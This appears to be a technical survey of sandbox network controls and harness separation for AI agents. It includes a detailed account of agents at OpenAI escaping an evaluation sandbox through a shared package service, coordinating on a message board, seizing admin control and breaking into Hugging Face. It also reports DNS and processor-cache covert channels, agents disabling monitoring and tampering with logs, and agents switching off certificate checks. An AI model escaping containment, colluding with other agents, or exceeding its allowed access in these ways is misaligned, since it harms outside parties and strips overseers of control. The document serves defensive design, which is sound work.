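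The proxy permits the download of version 4.1. The package manager first requests a connection to mirror.internal on port 443. The proxy finds that combination of host, port and program on the list, looks up the name and checks the address. It then decrypts the request, identifies it as a GET, and forwards it to the mirror.

Suppose the agent decides that the fault is in the billing code and tries to push a fix to the billing repository. A DNS filter, an address filter and a server-name check would all let the push through, because the host, address, server name and program are the same as for a permitted push. Git starts a push by requesting the repository's list of branches, here with a GET to `/billing.git/info/refs`. No rule matches that path, so the proxy returns a 403 before git sends any code.

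These rules cannot confine the agent to the fix-build branch, because git puts the branch name in the body of the request. A push to main would have the same method and path. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic built a git proxy that reads the contents of a push and checks that it goes to the configured branch. A company without such a proxy can protect the main branch on the repository host instead.

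The mirror can also be hard to reach because internal servers usually have private addresses, which proxies tend to block. OpenShell makes an exception for a hostname that the operator has listed exactly, and Claude Code also connects to permitted internal names. Codex still blocks a listed name if it resolves to a private address. To use the mirror by name, a Codex operator has to allow access to local and private addresses more generally.

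### What products allow by default

Default network access ranges from fully closed to fully open. OpenAI documents the default for Codex's cloud version in *Agent internet access*, and Cloudflare documents the default for its sandboxes in *Handle outbound traffic*.

| Product | Network access before anyone changes a setting | Rules available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, local | Off for commands in the sandbox | Domains |
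| OpenAI Codex, cloud | On during setup, off once the agent starts | Domains; can limit methods to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
| Claude Code | Sandbox off, so approved commands use the computer's own connection | Domains, with an empty list at first; the user can approve new ones |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | Domains and address ranges; method and path for chosen domains |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Open, with HTTPS interception on | Hosts and addresses; the operator's own code can check each HTTP request |
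| NVIDIA OpenShell | Closed except for listed destinations | Host, port and calling program; method and path |

E2B, another sandbox provider, also allows outbound access by default. OpenShell blocks it by default but comes with a list of exceptions. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, this list lets Claude Code work immediately, but the proxy blocks Codex's requests to its own model until the operator writes a full policy. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

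Several products also have settings that look like restrictions but leave traffic open:

- **Codex:** turning on network access for local commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate feature, `network_proxy`. The domain rules belong to that feature.
- **Claude Code:** if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a software package is missing, commands run without it by default. A setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.
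- **Vercel:** a rule for a particular path does not block the other paths on that domain. The operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Permitting an address range also lets code reach every address in it, whatever the domain rules say.
- **Cloudflare:** the operator's own checking code sees only traffic on ports 80 and 443. Traffic on other ports never passes through it, so the operator has to turn off general internet access to block that traffic.
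- **OpenShell:** rules on methods and paths start in audit mode, in which the proxy records a violation and forwards the request anyway. In the build repair, the push to billing would succeed until the operator switched the rule to `enforce`.

In each case an operator could write a correct list and still have an open network, so it is worth testing the restriction before relying on it.

### Effects on prompts and on task completion

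The 84% drop in permission prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code with both file and network restrictions in place. It measures convenience for users. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how many tasks failed because of it.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The agents worked first without restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally with a network allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and tighter limits on privileges. Under this strictest policy, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%.

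These results reflect network restrictions combined with other limits, and for two of the agents most of the drop in success came from losing administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, completed 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the strictest policy, which added the allowlist, file restrictions and extra privilege limits. Grok 4.5, running in Grok Build, completed 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9% under the same three conditions. The added limits therefore lowered Luna's success rate by under three points and did not lower Grok's, although with only three trials per task the small differences may be noise. Grok's cost for the whole benchmark rose from $81.59 to $123.49 when these limits were added.

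Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary errors. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution, rather than runs that stopped early. Clear refusal messages might reduce this wasted effort, but the researchers did not test them. Claude Code, for example, names the blocked host in the command's result. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, even for an agent that understood the policy.

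### Failed installations and rejected certificates

Agents most commonly need the network to install software. A single installation may contact several hosts, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. It offers a list of about 70 domains for common dependencies. The list saves work, but it includes all of GitHub, Google and Microsoft Azure, where many unrelated parties can store data.

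A narrower solution is to open the network for installation and close it before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version does this by default, and Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* gives an example that permits two hosts while packages install and then blocks all web requests. The systems behind Avalon-M1 also switch to the agent's own policy before its first command. This approach suits tasks whose dependencies are known in advance, but the build repair needs the mirror to stay available because the agent may have to try several versions of a library.

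Some programs cannot use a web proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain SSH and most database drivers fail even when their destination is allowed. Docker avoids part of this problem by sending all TCP traffic, including SSH, through a proxy on the host, with rules that can specify a port. Anthropic often suggests running an incompatible program outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access and the sandbox no longer restricts its network connections.

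Decrypting traffic at the proxy causes some connections to fail, because programs keep their lists of trusted certificate authorities in different places. simedw sets five environment variables to cover common tools, but a client that none of them covers will reject the proxy's certificate. Turning off certificate checking avoids the error, and simedw warns that agents are very good at finding this workaround. The insecure setting can then end up in the code the agent writes, even if it doesn't let the agent out of the sandbox.

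Some programs accept only a specific certificate or CA, a practice called pinning, and will reject the proxy however the operator configures the sandbox. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing the proxy's CA in the trust stores of both the system and individual programming languages, but still lists strict pinning as incompatible with interception. OpenShell lets an operator exempt a destination from decryption, but the proxy then can't apply rules to the method or path of requests sent there, so exempting the repository host would permit the push to billing.

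### Privacy and upkeep

A decrypting proxy can read everything that passes through it, including source code, passwords and private messages. Anyone who controls the proxy or its logs has the same access. For this reason, the system in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) checks only the server name and does not decrypt ordinary network traffic, accepting coarser rules in return. (It does place a separate proxy between the agent and its model, where the operator can read every prompt and response.)

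Vercel decrypts only connections to domains that have request rules. Like Cloudflare and OpenShell, it creates a different CA for each sandbox, which limits the damage if one CA's key leaks. In the build repair, privacy is a small concern because all three servers belong to the company and decryption reveals only data that they already receive. Privacy would matter more on a developer's laptop, where the same proxy might carry traffic to personal accounts.

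The list also needs maintenance, since services move to new hostnames and projects add dependencies. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a cycle in which the operator reads the log of refused connections, edits the rules, loads them into the running sandbox and checks that they have taken effect. Avalon-M1's proxy can log what it would refuse without blocking anything, and OpenShell's audit mode serves the same purpose for methods and paths. A trial in either mode helps an operator find missing entries before they break a build, but it gives the agent wider access, so it should use a task without sensitive data.

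Removing an entry may not take effect immediately. When an operator tightens OpenShell's rules, the proxy applies them to the next connection or web request but does not interrupt a raw data stream that is already open. An operator who wants to cut off all access at the end of setup also has to close existing connections or start the agent in a fresh sandbox.

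## Indirect routes out through permitted services

An allowlist limits which machines the sandbox can connect to, but those machines have their own connections. In the build repair, the company's mirror gets its packages from a public registry on the internet. (Version 4.2 is missing because an administrator has to approve each new version first.) The agent can't contact the registry directly, but if a request from the agent can make the mirror fetch something, the agent has an indirect route to the internet.

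A permitted service may fetch or forward data on the agent's behalf. It may also store text that others read, such as a comment on an issue or a file on a shared server. Another agent with wider access could read that text and might then follow instructions in it.

### Effective reach

An agent's effective reach is all the systems it can get to by following connections from the permitted services. A connection runs from system *u* to system *v* if *u* can send requests to *v*, or if *v* reads something on *u* that the agent can influence.

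Let *D* be the allowlist. The calculation starts with *R*₀ = *D* and repeats one step:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*v* : some *u* in *R*ₖ has a connection to *v*}

It stops when a step adds nothing new. Suppose the company's network has these connections:

```
sandbox          -> mirror, repository host, tracker
mirror           -> internet, second agent
repository host  -> build server
build server     -> internet
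second agent     -> mirror, internet
tracker          -> none
```

The mirror shows every user a list of recent downloads, which connects the first agent to a second agent that has web access for a different task. The build server tests the code after each push, so it runs whatever the first agent has written, and it downloads libraries directly from the internet.

- *R*₀ = {mirror, repository host, tracker}
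- *R*₁ = *R*₀ ∪ {internet, second agent, build server}
- *R*₂ = *R*₁, so the calculation stops.

The allowlist has three entries, but the agent can effectively reach six destinations, including the whole internet. The table shows what happens as the company removes connections one after another.

| Connections removed so far | Effective reach | Remaining routes to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six | Mirror, build server, second agent |
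| Mirror to internet | All six | Build server, second agent |
| Also build server to internet | All six | Second agent |
| Also mirror to second agent | Mirror, repository host, tracker, build server | None |

The first two removals don't reduce the effective reach, because one remaining route is enough to maintain it. A company that closed only the mirror's connection could reasonably but wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

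The result depends on which connections the company draws. It is safer to draw every connection the network allows a service to make, including those the service is not supposed to make for the agent. For example, the mirror's approval step should stop the agent from triggering a download, but a flaw in the mirror's software might let the agent get around it. Effective reach is then an upper limit for the connections drawn, since many routes would need a flaw that may not exist. It can still be too small if the drawing leaves something out. Raftari similarly recommends that security reviews test what an agent can reach by combining its tools, services and credentials, because each can look acceptable when reviewed alone.

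### The confinement problem

This problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information.

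He proposed a weaker rule called transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. Trusting a program here means believing that it won't leak the data or help a confined program to leak it. In the build repair, the company must therefore confine the mirror or have good reason to trust it. Correct delivery of packages is not a good enough reason, because a mirror can deliver the right packages and still be open to misuse by a client.

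Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are places that the confined program can write to and an outsider can read, such as a shared file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, which could have information encoded in it. In the build repair, the agent could encode information in the code it pushes.
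- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can detect the change in speed.

One of his examples shows that a program with read-only access can still send information. On some systems, no program can write to a file while another has it open for reading. The read-only program can therefore signal to an outsider by opening and closing a file, because the outsider can try to write to it and see whether the attempt fails.

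Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find every covert channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry. This limit is better at protecting secrets than at containing agents. A channel that leaks ten characters an hour would take years to leak a database, but ten characters may be enough for one agent to tell another to start a job.

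### Defences against indirect routes

A "read-only" package mirror can mean one that agents can't upload to, or one that holds a fixed set of packages and never fetches more. A company needs both properties. If agents can't upload but the mirror still downloads packages on request, they still have a route to the internet. A fixed mirror with no outside connection closes that route, but agents can then use only packages that somebody has already chosen. Agents can still signal to each other if the mirror shows them what others have downloaded, and a flaw in its software might let them write to it.

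**A separate instance and identity for each run.** If each run has its own copy of the mirror, text that one agent leaves there never reaches another. Separate identities let the company see which run made a request and cut off that run alone. Running many copies costs more, however. Separation also doesn't restrict a copy's own internet connection, and copies on the same physical machine still share its processor and storage.

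**Limits on methods and volume.** The allowlist for the build repair already restricts the mirror to GET requests. The company could also cap the number of requests, which slows down an agent that is probing for flaws or copying out data. But the agent could still send small messages through its choice of packages. If a run may download 100 packages an hour from a list of 1,024, each choice can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so an hour of downloads can convey 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to anyone who can see which packages were chosen. That is enough for a short request or a typical access token. A cap also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a flaw that takes only one permitted request.

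An agent that needs to read the web can search pages the company saved beforehand instead of fetching them live, so its requests never leave the company's network. This protection disappears if the store fetches a page live whenever it has no copy, because it then works as a proxy to the internet. A strictly offline store goes out of date and makes some tasks impossible. Its pages may also contain prompt injections, which work just as well from a saved copy.

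**A second network barrier.** The company can put a firewall around the whole group of machines as well as around each sandbox. If each barrier fails in 1 of 100 attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000. But if both barriers let the mirror reach the internet, a single flaw in the mirror defeats both. The second barrier therefore has to restrict the mirror's own traffic, and someone who takes over the mirror or the sandbox must not be able to change the barrier's rules. The barrier also doesn't stop agents inside it from exchanging messages.

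### OpenAI's evaluation environment

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left their test environment through a package service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work.

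According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container. Runs needed the network only to install software, so OpenAI hosted a package service that let agents install packages without contacting public registries directly. This made the allowlist about as short as possible. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

But the package service could reach the internet, because it had to download packages. Many research runs also shared the same instance of the service and the same credential, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were all connected to it. Other workloads had access to a web cache that could retrieve internet content under central controls. In effect, a test run could therefore reach the internet and, through the package service, other agents.

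### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came during training, when agents had tasks they couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, and accidentally left a file on the service. On May 12, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note on the service asking whether any other agent could upload it.

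Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. At first, agents needed only the shared credential to post on it. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On the same day, other agents used the web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further requests. That activity was part of unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the July break-in. It shows that agents could use the cache to make changes on outside sites as well as read them.

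In late June, agents gained administrator control of the package service. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy use by the agents then brought the service down on July 4.

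Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new research runs, blocked the parts with the known flaw and limited the types of request that agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents regained internet access shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

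The repairs fixed the known flaw, but the new service still had a route to the internet and agents still shared it. They needed only another flaw to regain the same reach, and they found one. OpenAI adds that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

### From internet access to disclosure

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection as designed, but they didn't cover the package service, and the agent then got out through that.

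METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 8. About 1,200 of them joined the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

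One agent started that board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had found it and sent over a thousand messages. The July repairs had removed the shared credential, but the agents didn't need it. The minimal permissions for installing packages were enough because, as METR understands it, the developers of the package service did not design it to keep users from seeing each other's activity or communicating.

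Between July 11 and 13, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, partly by using login credentials they had found exposed online. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of accounts on the package service led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI found evidence of a connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its models' role on July 21, more than a week after the agents regained internet access.

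### Why the agents looked for a way out

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Some of the 198 may have been solvable, but METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with an impossible task.

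OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The technical report describes a search for solutions, while METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports METR's conclusion. It says that most of the agents already had the right flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

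The concentration on unsolved tasks matters for network design because hundreds of stuck agents may keep attacking a weakness that ordinary work would rarely touch. Restricting the network can make this worse if it makes more tasks impossible, as it did with the spreadsheet in May. Operators who remove a connection should check that the remaining tasks can be done without it.

### How OpenAI redesigned its network

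OpenAI's immediate response on July 20 was to block ExploitGym from running, deny all outbound traffic from the research containers at first, and delete the containers' private links to the web cache. It also blocked access to the package service, which it later removed from that environment, and required every run to use a small virtual machine as its sandbox.

The long-term plan in the technical report goes beyond blocking direct internet access, which is not enough when a run can still reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside. OpenAI calls these "transitive" paths. The plan addresses the routes from July as follows.

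| Weakness | OpenAI's change | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting service had internet access | Isolation, restriction or replacement of services that high-risk runs can reach | An unknown flaw in a service that remains |
| The web cache could act on live sites | No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk runs; cached access only where a workflow needs it | Misuse of the cache, if it can still fetch live pages |
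| One failure could open a path outside | Separate controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster | Traffic that both layers permit |
| A compromised service could open new network paths | Gateways and firewalls that runs and services cannot reconfigure | A flaw in the gateway or firewall |

Other research runs may still use the cache for live fetching, but only case by case. The plan also adds monitoring for attempts to get around the restrictions and for unusually large data transfers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It had designed the controls so that compromising one run or service would not by itself give internet access. A significant number of research workloads were still paused while staff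 moved them to the new environment.

The redesign did not close every route. *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts that on September 20 a model in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog, a task unrelated to cybersecurity. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot. DNS is easy to leave off a network diagram because nearly every program uses it, but a DNS server that forwards queries to the internet is also a permitted service.

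OpenAI paused its most advanced training after that incident. In October it went further than the August plan and decided to end internet access during the training of its most capable models, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Those models still have to learn to search and browse, because users will ask them to. OpenAI therefore built an offline substitute from a large stock of web pages it had indexed and saved in advance, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*. The sandboxes can reach only such offline resources, not the live internet, other sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

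OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also covers tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break this boundary. Some results closely resemble Lampson's covert channels. Agents in separate virtual machines, with no network and no writable shared files, exchanged test messages through the processor cache that the machines shared. As 机器之心 explains, most of the channels the agents found were slow and hard to use.

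In most of these tests, the researchers had told the agents which channel to try or how to encode the messages. In another test, the researchers gave only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents worked out the rest. The tests therefore show what the agents can do when asked, but not that they would do it unprompted. For most companies, a slow channel between two isolated machines is a minor concern compared with a shared mirror. It matters more if one of the machines has internet access, because the channel then gives the other machine an indirect route to the internet.

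### Whether production safeguards would have been enough

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. It tested them partly on records of the incident and partly in a new evaluation that it created afterwards, and it reports several results:

- Its filters for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the agents' output on the high-risk ExploitGym tasks.
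- In the new evaluation, the ChatGPT harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested.
- Its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

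The results are good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. They also support a conclusion from OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Unlike an allowlist, a monitor can detect an agent using a route that nobody had anticipated.

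OpenAI describes the experiments with the Codex harness and the automatic reviewer as preliminary. It tested the safeguards and improved its monitor's ability to find this type of behaviour after the event, when it knew what to look for. The technical report gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether staff could have acted on every warning. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or OpenAI's planned repairs, which were outside the scope of its investigation.

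A hundredfold reduction also doesn't eliminate the behaviour. Lee and Lee point out that controls of this sort "lower a rate", whereas the agents in July were actually limited by whatever boundary OpenAI could enforce. If the 1,200 agents on the message board had fallen by the same factor, 12 would have been left, and it took only one to start the board. This is a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured the tendency to attack infrastructure, not the tendency to join a message board. The true number could be lower, because fewer agents might have joined if they had seen fewer others taking part.

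OpenAI also had a reason to run the tests without some of these safeguards, because a filter that blocks dangerous cyber work would have blocked the ability it wanted to measure. Monitoring doesn't have this problem, and OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or evaluation. Its value depends on how staff respond to the alerts. The alert on June 27 led staff to the right evaluation and the right service two weeks before the break-in, but they let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

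## Running the reasoning component outside the execution environment

In July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. How much an agent gains this way depends on what else is on the machine. In the simplest design, one container holds the credentials, the session record, the harness and the code the model writes, so anyone or anything that takes over the container controls them all.

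### The single-container design

The first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, ran the harness inside the execution environment. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness could edit files directly, and engineers did not have to design interfaces between components. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes, but warns that it puts the harness and the model's commands inside the same boundary.

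A single compromise can then give an attacker access to everything in the container. Suppose the build repair runs this way and a library's install script is malicious. Unless something inside the container separates the script from the harness, the script can read the harness's tokens, change the program that checks tool calls and delete entries from the session record. A prompt injection may be enough even without a malicious script. Anthropic notes that such an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and that an attacker could then use a stolen token to start new sessions without restrictions.

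If the container crashed, the session was lost. Stuck containers were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a stopped container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell in the container, which often held the customer's data.

### Managed Agents step by step

In the design from April 2026, Anthropic splits the agent into a harness, a sandbox and a session. The session is an append-only log, meaning that the harness can add events but not change old ones. The build repair would go as follows:

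1. A harness starts, reads the operator's request from the session log and calls the model. No sandbox has to exist yet.
2. The model asks to run the build. The harness calls `execute(name, input)`, where the name identifies a tool and the input holds the command.
3. If there is no container, the service creates one from a standard recipe, `provision({resources})`. Here the resources would include a copy of the payments repository.
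4. The command runs in the container, and `execute` returns a string, in this case the error about version 4.2.
5. The harness records the event with `emitEvent(id, event)` and passes the string to the model, which proposes its next action.

Anthropic also keeps the access tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

The harness gets only a string back, so it works the same way whether the tool is a container, a customer's server or a phone. A malicious install script can return misleading text, but the interface gives it no way to run a command in the harness or edit the log. An attacker could still exploit a bug in how the harness processes that text.

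If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can try again in a new container. If the harness fails, a replacement starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event. However, if a harness crashes after a command has run but before logging the result, its replacement cannot determine from the log whether the command ran. Repeating a build is harmless, but a repeated command could also make a payment twice, so tools with lasting effects need a way to recognise duplicate requests.

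The log also does not contain the agent's files. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers who run their own harness, distinguishes three kinds of saved state: the harness's record of the run, the details needed to reconnect to an existing sandbox, and a snapshot of files from which to start a new one. After a crash during the build repair, the log would show that the agent had edited a settings file, but the edit itself would survive only in a snapshot or in a commit the agent had already pushed. Managed Agents saves a container's state when its session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026).

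Keeping the log outside the sandbox also helps investigators. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Code in a Managed Agents sandbox cannot tamper with the session log, but it can still affect what goes in, because the log records what the sandbox returned and not what happened inside it. If a script deletes a file and prints "build passed", the log will show the message but not the deletion.

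### Why the first response arrives sooner

Separating the harness also shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing its first piece of text. Anthropic found that the median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

Running the reasoning component outside the execution environment lets the model start sooner, though the model itself runs no faster. Under the old design, every session had to wait for its container to start, copy the repository and fetch pending events, even if the agent never ran a command. Now the model starts as soon as the harness has the pending events. The container starts in parallel, and sessions that use no tools skip it.

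The slowest sessions probably gained most because container set-up had taken up nearly all of their wait. If *s* is the set-up time and *m* is the rest of the wait, removing the set-up cuts the wait by *s*/(*s* + *m*). A 60% cut means that *s* = 1.5*m*, and a 90% cut means that *s* = 9*m*. This is approximate because *m* also varies between sessions, and Anthropic gives no figures in seconds.

A faster first token doesn't necessarily mean a faster task. The build repair needs a container almost immediately, so the only time saved is the set-up time that overlaps with the model's opening reasoning. Researchers are trying to shorten the remaining set-up time. *Readie* (2026) attributes slow starts to loading libraries and datasets, and starts sandboxes from snapshots that already have these in memory. SpecBox, a system described in *TideSand* (2026), predicts from the model's unfinished output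 that it will need a sandbox and begins preparing one.

### Which side the separation protects

Managed Agents protects the harness, the log and the tokens from code in the sandbox. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) focuses more on protecting the computer from the reasoning component. It assumes that an attacker may already control the model and its process. That process therefore cannot run anything and can only send proposals to a separate, trusted process, which checks them and carries out the ones that pass.

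The precedent is OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins. Its developers split it into a privileged process and an unprivileged one, so that an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process doesn't gain the privileged one's powers. To test the same idea for agents, Fokou left out the model and sent 280 adversarial tool calls directly to the checker. With default settings, the checker blocked 98.9% of them and raised no false alarms. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280. The set of attacks was fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the checker might do better.

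Moving the harness out of the sandbox can also weaken security, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code has an outside process that can exempt a command from its sandbox, and a persuasive injection can exploit this.

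Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine because the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. With the harness outside, the model can still respond and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic judges the security loss to be minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network access of any code the agent runs. That judgement is reasonable as long as the harness cannot run the model's commands anywhere else. Local MCP servers are an exception, as in Claude Code, because Anthropic moved them out of the virtual machine too.

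### Reasoning at the vendor, execution at the customer

A company may want an agent to work on servers that are reachable only from its own network. When the harness and sandbox shared a single container, Anthropic's customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Once the two were separated, customers could move only the sandbox into their own network.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the model runs at Anthropic and a program called a worker runs on the customer's infrastructure. Anthropic places the session in a queue, and the worker claims it. When the model requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and posts the result back. The worker needs only outgoing HTTPS connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar setup, with a program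 called an executor in place of the worker.

In the build repair, the mirror, the repository host and the tracker could all stay behind the company's firewall, but some of the source code would still leave. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature in May 2026, states that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. According to the more precise documentation, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. When the agent reads a source file, the file's text is a tool output, so Anthropic receives every part of the repository that the model reads.

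Moving the sandbox also doesn't change how long the vendor keeps this text. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that session history stays on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes it, which makes the service ineligible for zero data retention. OpenAI's Agents API is also ineligible, with or without a self-hosted sandbox. Anthropic offers a version of the whole service that customers can host themselves, which it doesn't exclude from zero data retention.

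The customer is responsible for containing the code. Anthropic's *Security model* lists setting the network rules, securing the sandbox image and isolating tool processes from each other as the customer's duties. If a company did not restrict outbound traffic, the sandbox would have access to the whole internet, even with the harness well separated from it.

### Services that host both components

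Google announced its Managed Agents in May 2026. Çevik and Schmid (2026) explain in *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* that a single request creates both an agent and a remote Linux environment for it. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* divides the service into an Agents API, which developers use to configure agents, and an Interactions API, which they use to send them work. This division doesn't show where the harness runs, but the overview describes the sandbox as where the agent "reasons, plans" and executes code, which sounds like the single-container design.

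*How Gemini Managed Agents Works under the Hood* (2026) explains that a program on Google's servers calls the model, sends its tool calls to the sandbox and collects the results. Google therefore separates reasoning from execution but hosts both. VentureBeat contrasts this with Anthropic's service, which lets companies control the execution side.

The services also differ in what agents share. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that every session gets a fresh container, even when several sessions use the same configuration. In Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, files last for seven days after the latest interaction, and several agents can work in one sandbox if the developer gives them the same identifier. Persistent files are useful for a long task, but they can carry a malicious instruction from one agent to the next. For this reason, *Containing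 the Autonomous Operator* recommends a temporary sandbox for each session.

OpenAI offers the widest choice of arrangements. Its *Architecture* describes an Agents API that can run without a sandbox, and *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes sandboxes for developers who run the harness themselves.

| Service | Who runs the harness | Who runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic, the customer or a sandbox provider |
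| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI | Nobody, OpenAI, the customer or a sandbox provider |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The customer | The customer or a sandbox provider |
| Google Managed Agents | Google | Google |

### Microsoft's layered design

In all these services, the model decides what happens next. Microsoft's *Where the agent decides, and where the tools actually run* describes a sample application in which ordinary code makes most of those decisions. The application turns software requirements into a technical design in seven steps, which the model cannot add to, skip or reorder. One step calls a model to review the requirements, and another lets an agent draft the design with four permitted tools.

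Two of the later steps run in separate execution environments on Microsoft's Azure cloud:

- **A disposable container** analyses reports of technical problems. It accepts at most 64 KB of input, runs one fixed function and has no outbound network access. It closes after the call.
- **A persistent virtual machine** holds a workspace. The application can run only five commands there, which people wrote in advance and which it selects by name. If it requests any other name, the call fails.

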